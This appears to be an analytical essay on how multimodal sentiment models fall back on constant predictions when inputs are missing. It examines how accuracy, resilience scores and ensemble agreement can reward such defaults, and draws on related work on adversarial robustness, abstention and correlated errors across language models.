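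The accuracy of most models depends somewhat on class balance, because accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by how common each class is. A model that correctly classifies 70% of positive clips and 70% of negative clips scores 70% on any mixture of the two. A model that always predicts the same class has recalls of 100% and 0%, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

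The same thing can happen within one dataset. The class that Zhang and colleagues call weakly negative is more common in MOSI's test set than in its training set, so a model that always chose it would score seven points higher on the test set than on the training set without having learned anything that generalizes. In the Senti-iFusion paper, Li and colleagues call Self-MM's accuracy at a missing rate of 0.9 "deceptively high".

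### Evaluation choices that favour a constant

A model can rank higher on accuracy averaged over missing rates if it ignores its input at the highest rates. Self-MM's seven-class accuracy on MOSI averages 29.55% over the ten rates, ranking sixth of the seven baselines. Replacing its predictions at the three highest rates with the most common class in the test set would raise its accuracy at those rates from between 18% and 21% to 22.7%, and its average to 30.5%, moving it into second place. It would also remove the predictions' correlation with the labels, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.34 at those rates.

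Choosing a different saved version for each type of metric adds to the problem. Suppose a model's default is equally likely to be just above or just below zero in each saved version. A version picked at random would score 50% on the non-neutral MOSI clips on average. If the experimenter picks the best of three independent versions, using data with the same balance as the test set, there is a 7/8 chance that at least one has a negative default, and the expected accuracy rises to 55.8% even though no version uses the input. The correlation in the same table row can come from another version, so a reader may never see that the accuracy came from a constant.

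Lin and colleagues plot each method in MissMAC-Bench by competence and resilience. Competence is the method's average score across the missing-modality conditions, and resilience is the standard deviation of those scores, where smaller is better. A model that always gives the same answer has a standard deviation of zero, the best possible resilience score. DCCA with the DeBERTaV3 encoder is an example. On MELD, it scores 48.1% accuracy and 31.3% weighted F1 with text alone, with audio and video alone, and in the most severe version of both random tests. Always answering "neutral" would give the same scores.

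The competence dimension partly offsets this, though how much depends on the metric. When about two thirds of the modalities are missing across the dataset, DCCA ranks sixth by accuracy but tenth by weighted F1 among the 14 methods with that encoder. Lin and colleagues also recognise the problem on MELD, where they attribute the stable scores to the models' focus on common emotions and warn of "potentially less generalization".

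A low standard deviation is a poor target even for good models. The ideal predictor that needs one of two clue words answers "negative" when erasure has removed both. Over missing rates from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy on the non-neutral MOSI clips averages 88.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Always answering "negative" averages 57.8%, with a standard deviation of zero. The better predictor looks less resilient by this measure because its accuracy has to fall as the clues disappear. Subtracting the score for always answering "negative" from the model's score in each condition would show how much the model still gains from its input.

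The score of the best constant prediction also limits how far a model's accuracy is likely to fall. Chen and colleagues describe a "slow decay" in ProMMA's scores as data goes missing, and credit the model's design. The limit may also help explain why the scores drop more sharply on MOSI than on MOSEI and SIMS when the most data is missing. A model with 85% two-class accuracy can lose 27 points on MOSI before it does no better than the best constant prediction, compared with 22 on MOSEI and 16 on SIMS. Its accuracy could therefore fall furthest on MOSI even if it lost evidence equally fast on all three datasets.

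Research on adversarial attacks includes an exact example in which a classifier that always answers "positive" does better on a measure of robustness than the classifier that is best without an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) considers inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε, and an attacker can move any input by up to ε.

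| Share of inputs | Best classifier without an attack | Always "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong without an attack | 0% | 50% |
| Right, but an attacker can change the answer | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong under attack | 100% | 50% |

The robust error, in the last row, is the sum of the other two rows. The constant classifier has the lowest robust error possible here, because an attacker can't change its answer by changing the input. The paper's training method adds a penalty for answers that change when the input changes slightly. As the weight on this penalty grows, the trained classifier in this example approaches the constant one.

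Under the attack, the classifier can't detect whether an input has been altered, so making it robust to altered inputs causes errors on clean ones. With erasure, a sentiment model receives [UNK] tokens and zeros that mark most of the damage. It can therefore process complete clips normally and make more cautious predictions only when these placeholders appear.

### When a default is the right answer

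The adversarial example also supports the objection to calling a constant output a failure, because no classifier could do better under that attack. Similarly, if all that survives of a review is the word "the" and a few scattered measurements of the voice and face, a sensible person would guess something near the average. More varied answers would add error unless the variation followed the labels. On this view, it is unfair to call a model "lazy" for giving the same answer when its input contains no evidence for a different one.

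The objection also applies to praising models for avoiding a default answer. Zhang and colleagues credit LNLN with still attempting to predict at r = 0.9, but a doctor who gave a different diagnosis for every blank X-ray would be worse than one who said the same thing each time. Attempting to predict is useful only if it improves the answers.

The objection justifies a default answer for clips that have lost their clues, but not for every clip. At r = 0.9, the ideal predictor with two clue words also defaults to "negative" for most clips, but it classifies the rest correctly. A model that always answered "negative" would differ from it only on clips where a surviving clue points to another answer. The model would get those clips wrong, but they have little effect on overall accuracy.

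Acting on a default answer can also be a mistake even when it is the best available guess. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining to answer. Always answering "non-negative" on MOSEI would average 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 4, or about −0.45 points per clip. Declining every time would score higher, but the sentiment models in the 2024 comparison cannot decline.

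### Caution under one training objective

Kang and colleagues used the same rewards to test whether falling back on a constant output can make a model cautious. They trained one network with squared error to predict the reward for naming each class and for abstaining. It then chose the action with the highest predicted reward. Another network was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy.

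With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right a tenth of the time and earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, while abstaining always earns 0. The reward network's optimal constant is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains when it falls back on that constant. The ordinary classifier learns to predict the correct label, which is never "abstain" for a training image, so it still names a class when it falls back on its own optimal constant.

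The researchers first added increasing noise to pictures of cars. As the noise increased, the reward network's predictions moved towards its constant, and it abstained more often. They then compared the reward network with an ordinary classifier on four image datasets, using five random seeds. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward network abstained more often and increasingly out-earned the classifier, which almost never abstained.

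Kang and colleagues also compared their reward network with an ordinary classifier that abstained whenever its highest probability was too low. They adjusted the classifier's confidence using the unfamiliar test data, which would not normally be available. With these rewards, the expected reward for answering is 5p − 4, where p is the chance of being right, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above 0.8. The reward network came fairly close to this classifier. Kang and colleagues say that their method probably isn't the best available and that they can't yet predict when networks will fall back on the constant.

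This comparison shows that cross-entropy doesn't rule out caution. The classifier's probabilities can contain the warning, but reporting only the top class discards it. The reward network's caution also depends on the penalty for wrong answers and on how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.05 points, the constant for each class would be about +0.06 and the network would guess. If one class made up 95% of the training data, its constant would be +0.75 even with the original penalty, so the network would name that class whenever it lost the signal.

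Sentiment models trained with Yu and colleagues' absolute error, or with LNLN's squared error, learn to predict one number per clip. Neither loss trains them to mark a clip as unreadable, so an output near zero can mean that the speaker is neutral or that the model couldn't detect the sentiment. LNLN could at least output its estimate of how complete the text is alongside its prediction.

### Four explanations for the same output

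A confusion matrix with one full column can result from several different situations, and more than one can apply to the same model.

| Situation | What would identify it | Evidence from the sentiment models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No usable information remains | Even the best possible predictor does no better than a constant | Ruled out for MOSI as a whole at r = 0.9, but likely for many single clips |
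| Information remains and the model ignores it | Another model does better with the same input | Strong for some models when the text is missing |
| The default is wrong for the training data | It lies far from the optimal constant for the training loss | Strong for Self-MM and NIAT on MOSI |
| The default is sound, but the model reports it as a confident answer | The output for an unreadable clip looks like the output for a clear one | Applies to any model that reports only a score |

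At r = 0.9 on MOSI, the baselines' predictions still correlate with the labels more than expected by chance, so some information survives in the test set as a whole and the models use some of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the failure when they say that the models hardly learn anything useful for prediction.

The tests without text give the clearest evidence that models fail to use available information. BBFN and NIAT have correlations of about −0.01 on MOSI, while IMDer reaches 0.386 with the same audio and video features. With the DeBERTaV3 encoder, the gap between MCTN and CRA on MOSEI is about as large. The scores don't show whether the weaker models never learned to use this information or learned to use it but couldn't once the text was removed.

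Self-MM's negative default is a mistake given its training labels, which a positive constant would fit better. The mistake helps its score on the test set, where most non-neutral clips are negative. NIAT appears to default to about −2 without text, which is even further from the constant that best fits the training labels.

LNLN's default may be reasonable, in which case the fault lies mainly in presenting it as an ordinary prediction.

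The published results can't show whether answers are nearly constant at r = 0.9 because few clues survive or because the models fail to use most of those that do. One test would be to run each model many times on the same clip, erasing different parts in each run, and compare the outputs. If the answer shifts in the right direction when "boring" survives instead of "the", the model still uses the word. An answer that stays the same whichever word survives would mean that the model doesn't use evidence that people could.

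### Agreement between models with the same default

A model's answer is evidence about a clip's label only if that answer is more likely under one label than under another. A model that always outputs "negative" is just as likely to do so for a positive clip as for a negative one, so its answer doesn't change the odds of either label, and neither does agreement among several such models.

Models that occasionally depart from their default answer provide a little more information. Suppose eight models each answer "negative" for 96% of negative clips and 94% of positive ones, and depart from "negative" independently. Each "negative" multiplies the odds that the clip is negative by 0.96 / 0.94, or 1.02. Of the non-neutral MOSI clips, 57.8% are negative, and agreement among all eight models raises that probability only to 61.8%. A single "positive" multiplies the odds that the clip is positive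 by 0.06 / 0.04, or 1.5, which is a larger change than eight "negative" answers produce together. A majority vote would discard that "positive", even though it is the most informative answer.

Because models tend to give the same output when their inputs are heavily corrupted, agreement is a dangerous measure of confidence. If a system accepts answers when its models agree and sends disagreements to a person, heavily damaged clips will be the most likely to skip human review. The models may agree perfectly about a clip that contains almost nothing, yet disagree about one that is complete but ambiguous.

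Language models show a related problem on intact inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' answers correlate more with one another than with the correct answers, especially when the models are large or come from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair, since finding that model requires questions with known answers. The shared errors seem to come from tempting wrong options, so they aren't evidence that models give a default answer regardless of the question.

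For k models whose errors vary equally and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard formula for the number of independent models they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.77 between AI forecasters and concluded that three of them are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The formula gives 1.2 for three, and 1.3 is the limit as the number of forecasters grows. Constant sentiment models are a more extreme case. If one always outputs −1 and another always outputs +0.2, their errors still rise and fall together perfectly from clip to clip, so ρ is 1 and any number of them is worth one. Averaging their answers produces another constant.

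But high error correlation doesn't prove that models share a mechanism. Suppose two models use completely different clues, each has a correlation of 0.2 with the labels, and each shrinks its answers as an ideal predictor would. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.96, because most of each error is the part of the label that neither model can predict. Averaging the two models' answers barely reduces the error, but it raises the correlation with the labels from 0.20 to 0.28. Combining models can therefore improve the ranking of clips even when their errors are highly correlated.

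How alike models seem also depends on which models are compared. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examines methods that test whether models agree more than the difficulty of each question would explain. If all the models in a comparison behave alike, their shared behaviour can be misread as difficulty. Adding more varied models made the original ones look more alike. In a comparison of sentiment models that all default to "negative", every positive clip would look hard. Adding ratings from people given the same surviving fragments would help show which clips are actually hard.

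Different names or developers are weak evidence that models will fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds little diversity across 20 providers and argues that diversity is a relation between models, so testing each one alone can't measure it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models reduced shared failures but improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if the models failed independently. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) notes that the differences between models' errors limit how much any method of combining their answers can gain.

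For multimodal systems, this measurement needs to use the kind of damage the backup is supposed to handle, because two models that make different mistakes on complete clips may have the same default output once the text is gone. A backup can help if it has a separate microphone or an undamaged transcript, which gives it information the main model lacks. It can also help if it makes better use of what is left, as the text-only models of Sui and colleagues did when the image was missing. But if the damaged clip is the only source and its clues are gone, no backup can do better, and the useful response is to report that the clip is unreadable.
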